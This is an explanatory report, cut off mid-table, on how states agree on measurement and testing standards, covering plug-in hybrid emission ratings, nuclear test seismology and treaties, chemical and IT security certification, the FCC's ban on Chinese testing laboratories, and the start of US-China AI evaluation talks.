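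The main reason for the gap is that owners charge their cars less often than regulators expected. But Plötz and colleagues found that even frequently charged cars burn about 2.8 litres per 100 km on average, so more charging would not close the whole gap.

The gap also keeps widening. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports a later Transport & Environment analysis of 220,000 cars. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted an average of 138 g/km, against an official 28 g/km. For those registered in 2024, the real average rose to 145 g/km, while bigger batteries lowered the official figure to 24 g/km.

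### The fight to keep the assumption

These ratings count towards each carmaker's CO₂ target, so a low rating can save a company from fines. German companies have the most at stake. By the VDA's own figures, the German industry accounted for 57 per cent of new plug-in hybrids in the EU from January to July 2025. Transport & Environment estimates that four carmaker groups avoided more than €5 billion in fines from 2021 to 2023 because of the low ratings, and that Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and BMW accounted for 89 per cent of the savings. Renault and Stellantis, which sell fewer plug-in hybrids, gained little or nothing.

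In 2025 the VDA, which represents German carmakers, asked the EU to suspend the revisions. It proposed showing drivers how much they drive on electricity, or making cars require a charge every 500 km. Plötz and colleagues estimate that the display would cut real emissions by at most 7 g/km and the required charging by another 2–3 g/km, both far too little to close the gap.

Carmakers and suppliers again asked for a freeze in *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), a letter of 2 March to the Commission's president. In June the Commission still planned to update the factor on 29 November. On 28 November it proposed postponing the update until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026).

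The Commission says the delay gives carmakers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges. A longer range could help if owners used it, but Transport & Environment found that cars with a range above 75 km emitted more on average than those with 45–75 km, partly because they were heavier and had more powerful engines. Cars sold since 2023 may do better. If so, regulators could see this in on-board data and raise the assumed share.

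Plötz and colleagues calculate that real fuel consumption would still be about twice the official figure under the 2025 formula, and 40 per cent above it under the planned revision. Transport & Environment estimates that the gap under the revision would be 18 per cent. By either estimate, the freeze leaves a large known error in the ratings of the cars it covers.

The role of national governments is less clear than the industry's. Energy Connects' *EU Mulls Five-Year Respite From Combustion Ban for Hybrids* reported that Germany and the prime ministers of six other countries pressed in late 2025 for plug-in hybrids to stay on sale after 2035, which is a different request from freezing the utility factor. The Commission wants the freeze to apply retroactively from 29 November, but member states and the European Parliament can still object.

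## How did the Cold War powers agree on measuring nuclear explosions?

The parties to the telephone, drug and car standards were mostly allies and trading partners. The United States and the Soviet Union were military adversaries when they started negotiating in 1958 over how to detect each other's nuclear tests. Each feared that the other would test in secret, and the Soviet government also feared that foreign monitors would spy. It took them 30 years to agree on how to measure the size of an explosion. A right to inspect the site of a suspected secret test has still not come into force.

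### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to police a test ban. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint team. On the other side, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent a delegation. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, only the Soviet delegation contributed anything of substance.

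The two sides disagreed about what the meeting was for. The Americans wanted to find out whether monitoring was possible, and their State Department sent only three junior observers. The Soviet government regarded the talks as a formality on the way to a ban and sent a senior diplomat, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

The experts soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the oceans. A deep underground test releases no debris, so monitors have only its seismic waves, which look much like those of a small earthquake. To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some. The Western experts wanted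 at least five stations to record a clear first motion.

The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Yield, the energy of an explosion, is measured in kilotons (kt), each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt.

| Proposal | Explosion size | Control posts on land |
|---|---|---|
| American calculation | 1 kt | About 650 |
| Soviet proposal | 1 kt | 100–110 |
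| Soviet design for larger explosions | 5 kt | 130 |
| Agreed network, based on a British proposal | 5 kt | 160–170 |

About ten ships would supplement the posts. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt or more, leaving 20 to 100 a year unexplained.

Scoville saw Soviet interests behind several technical positions. The Soviet experts made detection look easy, which reduced the number of foreigners on Soviet soil. For weeks they resisted using aircraft to collect debris, then accepted flights in the host country's own planes with foreign observers aboard. They also proposed using existing seismic stations, but the Western experts objected that a host could swap a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. But the Soviet experts also pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kt, which Scoville reasonably took as evidence that they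 were not planning to cheat.

The two sides still disagreed about when to hold inspections. The West wanted one after every unexplained event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### Scientists divided by nationality

The experts had based their seismic conclusions on one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. The following January, American negotiators said that the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kt or more, because many more earthquakes resembled a 5 kt explosion than the experts had thought. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum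 of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data for months. When scientists from both sides met in November 1959, they disagreed about nearly everything. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists' positions split by nationality, with no Soviet scientist defending the American seismograph and no American criticizing it.

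The most important dispute was over the relation between yield (Y, in kilotons) and seismic magnitude (M), a measure of the strength of the waves:

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1 kt explosion, the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 1 kt explosion, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. The two formulas agree at about 45 kt and diverge for smaller explosions, which were the ones that mattered for a ban. The Soviet scientists had left the smaller explosions out of their calculation, so their formula had the least support in that range.

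But the American estimates were also badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero.

The data were thin enough for each group to reach the conclusion its government preferred without necessarily being dishonest. Barth found no evidence that the Americans were told to exaggerate the difficulties or that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

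### The big hole

American scientists also presented a way to cheat. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves would be much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300 kt explosion might look like a 1 kt explosion.

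Latter opposed a test ban, but he presented the theory with Hans Bethe, who supported one. This is good evidence that the idea was more than a political tactic. The Soviet experts first refused to discuss the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. They later accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could apply it in practice.

Both sides were partly right. The greatest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 National Academies report summarized in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). In hard rock the factor would be only 20 to 40. Digging the cavity is also difficult. In 1962 American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging.

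### Haggling over inspections

Because so many events were unexplained, the two sides began arguing about how many each could inspect. In 1960 the United States replaced automatic inspections with an annual quota.

| Date | American demand for inspections in the USSR | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No figure |
| 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8–10 | 2–3 |

The American retreat had some technical basis. In 1962 American seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to 40 a year, and expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events.

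The remaining gap also affected how likely inspectors were to visit the site of a secret test. Suppose 12 events a year are unexplained, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. They have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 67 per cent chance with eight. If three of the 12 events are tests, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 62 per cent with three inspections and 98 per cent with eight. A visit might still find nothing, because the radioactive material would be in a small volume deep underground and inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to reach it.

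Seismologists could supply such probabilities, but they could not say what chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or how many visits it could safely allow. Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over those questions, exchanging letters about the number of visits. Further talks on automatic seismic stations ended with the United States asking for seven in the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union offering three.

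### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a moratorium on underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in only ten days of talks. The treaty had no verification provisions because each state could monitor the banned tests with its own equipment.

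The unresolved dispute over inspections and the apparent weakness of seismology were important reasons for leaving out underground tests. Kennedy also lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban. But better seismology might not have been enough, because the American military wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme a condition of supporting even the limited treaty. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

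Those tests gave seismologists a much better way to recognize an explosion than first motion, which had proved very unreliable because background noise often hides whether a recording starts by moving up or down. Researchers found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces weaker surface waves, which travel along the ground. In one comparison from Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times as large.

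Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better. So the experts had chosen a poor indicator, but their network would have worked with a better one.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

In 1974 the two powers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. One negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegations left the limit to their leaders. He had expected a single limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

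Monitors on another continent can measure an explosion's seismic magnitude, but not its yield in kilotons. Magnitude is the logarithm of the size of a seismic wave, adjusted for distance, so an increase of one unit means a wave ten times as large. Monitors calculate one magnitude, mb, from P-waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and another, Ms, from surface waves.

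Converting mb to yield requires a formula for the site. Richards and Zavales give one published in 1981 for typical explosions in Nevada and one published in 1992 for Balapan, the main testing area at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan:

- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 6.0. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kt. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kt. The Nevada formula therefore makes a test comfortably within the limit appear to exceed it by a factor of two and a half.

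This is because Nevada lies over hot, tectonically active rock that absorbs P-waves, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is stable and lets more of their energy through. An early hint came in 1960, when the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of conventional explosives in Central Asia had produced waves as strong as a 5 kt explosion would under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not accept the claim because it came without supporting details.

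Geology would also have made a limit on magnitude unfair. In 1960 both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. By the later formulas, that limit would have allowed explosions of about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk. A limit in kilotons treated both countries equally, but only if they could agree on how to convert magnitude to kilotons.

### Accusations of cheating

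American scientists had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, but their government did not accept it until 1977. Evernden and Marsh (1987) report in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that even then the government subtracted only 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula. They thought the right correction for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45. The next table shows the effect on the magnitude 6.0 test.

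| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield | Over the 150 kt limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 kt | Yes |
| 0.2 (official from 1977) | 209 kt | Yes |
| 0.35 (a lower scientific estimate) | 137 kt | No |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 103 kt | No |

According to Evernden and Marsh, the Reagan administration based its claims of Soviet violations on the official correction, and the government never explained why it had chosen such a small one. Evernden had helped discover the effect, so he was defending his own work. But surface waves, which the deep rock hardly weakens, also supported 0.45. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had published the careful magnitudes used in this comparison. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached a similar view of the Soviet tests, and its view carries extra weight because its business depended on testing.

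The evidence did not completely clear the Soviet Union. Even with a correction of 0.45, five large tests came out at 155 to 195 kt, averaging about 175 kt. Raising the correction by 0.05 would lower that average to about the 150 kt limit, but nobody knew the right value that precisely, so the tests could have been slightly over the limit or exactly at it.

Van der Vink and Paine go further than Evernden and Marsh, arguing that opponents of a test ban deliberately misrepresented the uncertainties as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. The unexplained correction is consistent with that charge but does not prove intent. The dispute helped keep the treaty in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon calls it in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

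### Each side measures the other's bomb

The surest way to calibrate a test site is to record an explosion of known yield there. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The first explosion was in Nevada in August, and the second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Americans used a system called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with an electrical cable placed in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the speed without any assumption about the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer. They still need information about the rock around the bomb, and foreign technicians have to work close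 to a secret weapon. President Reagan nevertheless called the method nonintrusive and said the results should persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

Seismologists also measured the Soviet explosion. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated its yield at 118 kt, using waves that travel through the Earth's crust, recorded at four stations within 750 km. Another analysis, based on P-waves, gave 112 kt. Such close estimates from different waves suggest that seismic methods were reliable. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with yields that the Soviet Union had released for Semipalatinsk, and concluded that crustal waves could give very accurate estimates. But the study also confirmed a difference between the north-eastern and south-western parts of the same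 testing area, so one calibration shot could not calibrate the estimates for every explosion.

The experiment showed that adversaries could measure each other's weapons without giving away too much. By 1990 the two governments had agreed on new verification procedures, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after they signed it. Van der Vink and Paine credit the negotiations with changing American attitudes to Soviet compliance.

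Seismologists outside government may have needed the experiment least, since several had already worked out roughly the right correction. It probably helped most by giving officials on both sides measurements from their own instruments, so they no longer had to trust the other side's figures.

### The network today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is designed to have 170 seismic stations and other instruments that detect sound waves and radioactive particles. A 1960 plan for the Geneva network had the same number of seismic stations. In February 2026, 307 of the treaty network's 337 planned facilities were certified and operating.

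The treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026), states that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, a tenth of the yield the experts of 1958 had aimed for. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, which is strong evidence that it works for explosions of that size.

The current dispute concerns smaller explosions. On 6 February 2026, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. Another US official later put its magnitude at 2.75. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so the accusation served US policy whether or not it was true.

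The network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question. The CTBTO (2026) later said that both were far below 500 tons and that these data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a pattern of waves consistent with an explosion. But in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), NORSAR's head of verification cautioned that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it, and that it could have been natural. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

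If the Semipalatinsk formula held for Lop Nur, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tons of TNT. Decoupling in a hard-rock cavity is expected to make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is, so a decoupled explosion of that magnitude would be 100 to 200 tons. The Nevada formula would give yields seven times as large. Both formulas come from explosions thousands of times larger, at other sites, so this rough calculation shows only that the American claim is physically possible.

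Researchers are trying to improve the evidence. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) searches that day's recordings again by matching their wave patterns against one another. At sites with good records of past explosions, this method might reveal new ones of only a few tons. According to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme, the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to learn more about the signals from decoupled tests.

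### What measurement could not decide

The protocol measured yield well once the parties had data from explosions of known yield at the same site. It measured yield poorly when one side applied the formula for its own test site to the other side's. This error was technical at first but became political after 1977, when better corrections were available.

Governments have to judge how small a test a ban must be able to detect, because seismic measurements cannot settle the question. The National Academies concluded that tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield designs. A government may consider such tests too minor to matter or too dangerous to risk. According to Richards and Zavales, a persistent problem in test-ban debates is that governments ask technical experts whether monitoring is good enough, when the experts can say only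 how good it is.

Inspections are still as political as they were in 1963. The treaty provides for them, but *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that it needs nine more ratifications to take effect and that the United States, Russia and China are among the states refusing to ratify. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026. Until the treaty takes effect, inspectors have no right under it to inspect Lop Nur.

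## When do states accept test results from another country's laboratories?

Governments often rely on foreign laboratories because they cannot test every pesticide, firewall or phone that crosses a border themselves. OECD countries have had to accept each other's chemical safety data since 1981, and several Western governments agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's security certificates for IT products. The United States also accepted tests of phones and other radio devices from laboratories in China, but in October 2026 it voted to stop. In 1988, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the other's bomb with their own instruments, because neither trusted the other's figures.

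### Chemicals: sharing the data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must give regulators studies of the pesticide's effects on animals such as rats and fish. The OECD's 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) requires member governments to accept such studies from each other if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The guidelines set out the test method, including how many animals to use and which organs to examine. Good Laboratory Practice covers how the laboratory organizes its work and keeps records.

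Good Laboratory Practice began as a response to fraud in the 1970s, when American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing companies, had fabricated results from animal studies. Laboratories now have to write a plan before each study, put one person in charge, have separate staff check the work and keep the raw data, so that an inspector can trace a number in the final report back to a particular animal. These rules make results more trustworthy, but they don't make a test any better at measuring what it is meant to measure.

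Each government inspects its own laboratories, and the OECD sends inspectors from other countries to check how well it does this. A regulator in Brazil can therefore rely on German inspectors without visiting German laboratories. If the regulator doubts a particular study, it can ask the German authorities to audit it.

The system has been open to countries outside the OECD since 1997. A newcomer must have its inspection programme evaluated before the others have to accept its data. The OECD lists seven non-member countries as full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China and Russia are not on the list.

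A government that accepts a study is still free to decide what to do about the chemical. Suppose rats show no harm from a pesticide at a daily dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. Country A sets the human limit a hundred times lower, at 0.1 mg. Country B sets it another ten times lower, at 0.01 mg, to protect children. If people are likely to take in 0.05 mg, A approves the pesticide and B refuses it, although both accepted the same study. American law requires this extra factor of ten for pesticides in food, unless the evidence shows that children would be safe without it.

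Governments can also demand different sets of studies. MAD covers only non-clinical data, so it did not prevent Japan from requiring local trials in patients.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organization's whole chemical safety programme saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. That is 75 per cent more than the OECD's 2010 estimate of about €177 million, or 40 per cent more without the roughly €61 million from biocides, such as disinfectants, which the earlier estimate left out. OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* credits the full €309 million to Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which probably overstates MAD's share a little, since the programme also shares other work on chemicals. The OECD is estimating the value of its own programme, and the result depends on how many studies companies would otherwise have repeated.

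### IT security: sharing the certificate

The Common Criteria is a method for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. It replaced several national and regional schemes. The US Defense Department's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, ranked products on a single scale that combined their security features with how thoroughly evaluators had checked them. In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom introduced a joint scheme that rated security features and the thoroughness of the checks separately. A company that sold in both the United States and Europe could need two evaluations.

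France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States merged their computer security criteria into the Common Criteria during the 1990s. They kept the European practice of specifying a product's security functions separately from how thoroughly those functions are evaluated. Five of the six countries agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's certificates, and about 30 countries now take part.

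The maker, or sometimes a group of buyers, first specifies what the product should protect, against which threats and under what assumptions. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against these claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) shows how thorough the check was:

| Level | Official description | Attacker that the evaluators assume | Recognized abroad before 2014 | Recognized abroad since 2014 |
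|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic | Yes | Yes |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic | Yes | Only with a shared profile |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Slightly above basic | Yes | Only with a shared profile |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate | Only as EAL4 | Only as EAL2 |
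| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High | Only as EAL4 | Only as EAL2 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High | Only as EAL4 | Only as EAL2 |

A product with very few security claims can get a high level if evaluators check those claims thoroughly, so a level does not measure security directly.

Members narrowed their recognition in 2014 largely because the general method leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment, so an EAL4 evaluation in one country could involve different work from one in another. Under the new agreement, recognition above EAL2 requires a shared profile. Experts from several countries write each profile for one type of product, such as firewalls, and include specific tests for the laboratory to run. The United States had already moved to profiles of this kind because it found the old evaluations slow, expensive and hard to compare.

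A smaller group of European countries continued to recognize each other's deeper evaluations, especially of smart cards. This suited France and Germany commercially because they have large smart-card industries, but their laboratories also had long experience with such products, so it is hard to separate the commercial motive from the technical one.

### Does a certificate mean that a product resists attack?

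Critics say the Common Criteria rewards good paperwork more than good security. Vendors spend much of an evaluation producing design documents, sometimes after they have finished the product. The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration, so a customer who installs a security update may no longer be running the certified product.

The best-known example is Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 based on a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that the certificate was little evidence of how secure a computer connected to the internet would be. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and other versions of Windows. The evaluators may have checked every claim correctly, but the assumed conditions did not match ordinary use.

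Defenders reply that buyers can read the assumptions, and that documents help evaluators find design flaws that testing a finished product from the outside would miss. Evaluators also try to break in, and at the higher levels they assume a skilled attacker. This is a fair defence of the method, but even thorough evaluations can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon, some of them certified at EAL5 or above, generated weak encryption keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. One failure does not show how often certificates are wrong. Estimating that reliably would require comparing similar certified and uncertified products after years of use.

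The shared profiles improve reliability, since two laboratories that run the same specified tests are more likely to agree. It is less clear that they improve validity, because an attacker can try something the specified tests don't cover.

### Why China and Russia stayed outside

China and Russia have adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, but neither has joined the recognition agreement, and they certify products through their own laboratories. In 2008 China announced that 13 types of security product would need Chinese certification. Foreign governments and companies feared that makers would have to hand over source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. China later limited the requirement to government purchases.

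Russia's certification can also involve searching the source code for hidden functions. In 2017 the American company Symantec said it had stopped allowing such reviews because it did not consider one of the Russian laboratories independent enough of the government.

China and Russia may sincerely worry about hidden functions in American software. But inspectors who could find these functions would also find flaws to exploit. Both states therefore have security reasons to keep testing at home, and other states have security reasons to object.

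### The American ban on Chinese laboratories

A phone needs approval under the FCC's programme before it can go on sale in the United States. A laboratory measures the phone's radio interference and its specific absorption rate (SAR), which is the rate at which the body absorbs its radio energy. A private certification body then reviews the report and grants the approval. Until 2014 the FCC recognized laboratories only in the United States and in countries that had signed a mutual recognition agreement. It then began recognizing accredited laboratories elsewhere, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026).

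Laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6 per cent of the devices approved in 2024, and those in countries with an agreement tested 12.5 per cent. Laboratories in countries with no agreement tested the remaining 84 per cent, approximately. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories tested more than 82 per cent of newly approved devices in 2025.

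In May 2025 the FCC barred any laboratory owned, controlled or directed by a "prohibited entity", a term that covers foreign adversary governments and companies on several American security lists. A stake of 10 per cent counts as ownership or control, and laboratories must report stakes of 5 per cent or more. By April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories. About 600 were still recognized, so most testing could continue.

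The second stage goes much further. On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to bar laboratories in China and any other country that denies reciprocal treatment to American laboratories. The ban takes effect in December 2028, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). A laboratory in Shenzhen will lose its recognition even if a European company owns it.

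### How strong are the stated grounds?

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that laboratories see confidential information about products months before release, and that they could steal it or let insecure equipment into the country. As evidence of the risk of theft, the FCC's April order cites how quickly Chinese phone makers imitated the iPhone X and its face recognition. This evidence is weak because the phone was already on sale and the order does not trace the copying to a laboratory.

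The legal argument in the FCC's order is better. The FCC can compel an American laboratory to answer questions, but it has struggled even to deliver legal papers to some foreign companies. Chinese law may also force a private laboratory to cooperate with the intelligence services, in which case private ownership offers little protection. These are reasons to consider a laboratory's location as well as its owner, but they show only that Chinese laboratories could do harm. The order does not compare their measurements with those of American laboratories on the same devices.

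There is also good evidence of a commercial interest, though the security concern may still be genuine. The FCC openly asked whether a ban would promote the testing industry in the United States and partner countries. One company, RF Safety Laboratory, had asked the FCC to refuse laboratories in countries that insist on local testing, and the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had also called for restrictions based on reciprocity. The rule adopted in October is based on reciprocity too.

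China's market regulator objected that the FCC's measures broke the WTO treaty's rule against discrimination. The FCC replied that the provisions China cited do not cover laboratory accreditation. The treaty also gives members considerable discretion to refuse foreign testing.

*US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who complains that the ban assumes labs are a risk because of their national origin, without evidence of specific violations. Judging by the published evidence, that criticism is largely fair.

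China also retaliated in August 2026 by banning dealings with Compliance Testing, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026). It threatened further measures if the United States added restrictions. A trade group for laboratories in the United States also asked the FCC for narrower wording, according to Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*.

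The practical difficulty is capacity. If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test about five and a half times as many as they did in 2025. If American laboratories did all the testing, they would have to do more than 20 times their current work. The testing company Element, which Chi quotes, expects longer waits and higher costs, partly because Chinese laboratories are close to the factories.

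The FCC's 2025 cost estimate covered only paperwork, not the cost of moving tests for the American market out of China, where most of them are done. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) reports that the agency expected each of 706 organizations to need two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour and eight hours of administrative work at $57 an hour. That comes to about $746,000 a year in total.

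### Which conditions made acceptance last?

These cases suggest four conditions that should help a state to trust foreign results:

| Condition | Chemicals | IT security | Chinese laboratories and the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Yes, but the general levels leave much to judgment | Yes, except for some new technologies |
| Inspection of laboratories | By the home government, which foreign inspectors evaluate | By the home scheme, which other members assess | By American accreditors, at least every two years |
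| Comparison tests on identical samples | Common before the OECD adopts a new method | Rare | Certifiers retest some approved products |
| The accepting state keeps the final decision | Yes | Partly, since the certificate contains a judgment but nobody has to buy the product | Yes, since certifiers must be in the United States or a partner country |
| Outcome | In force since 1981 | Narrowed in 2014 | Ends in December 2028 |

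Published methods matter most when they leave little room for interpretation. IT laboratories used a public method for years, but members still lost confidence in each other's EAL4 certificates. The chemical guidelines are more specific, and a regulator that receives the full data can also check the conclusions.

Comparison tests could have shown whether the IT levels meant the same thing everywhere. Before the OECD adopted a rat test for chemicals that act like oestrogen, laboratories in several countries ran it on the same coded substances. Two countries could likewise evaluate the same firewall and compare results, but they seldom do because an evaluation can take a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

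The chemical system probably stayed stable mainly because each state makes the final decision itself. A government that distrusts a pesticide can refuse it without rejecting the foreign study. Common Criteria members commit to more because they accept another country's judgment that a product meets its claims. They limited that commitment when their confidence fell.

But the Chinese laboratories met most of these conditions and still lost their recognition. American organizations accredited them, and certifiers in the United States or partner countries decided whether to certify the products. These safeguards address incompetent or dishonest measurement, but they do little to stop a laboratory from measuring a phone correctly and then passing its design to a competitor. Retesting a random sample of phones would catch false results but not leaks. The FCC also notes that accreditors do not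 consider national security at all.

The United States had also opened its programme to Chinese laboratories without an agreement that gave American laboratories the same access in China, so it had less to lose by shutting them out. Countries that leave the chemical or IT agreements lose acceptance of their own laboratories' work. The October rule makes recognition depend on reciprocity. If China gave American laboratories the same access, private laboratories there could presumably qualify again, although they would still see new phones before release and be subject to Chinese law.

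## Who is negotiating AI evaluation standards, and what does each side want?

The United States voted to stop accepting phone test results from Chinese laboratories, even though the laboratories used methods that American regulators had approved. The two countries do not yet share a method for testing AI models. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but by early December neither seems to have published a proposal for a common test. Most work on evaluation methods takes place in other bodies, and none of those that test the most advanced models includes both countries.

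### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

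The two governments described the agreement differently, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) show:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
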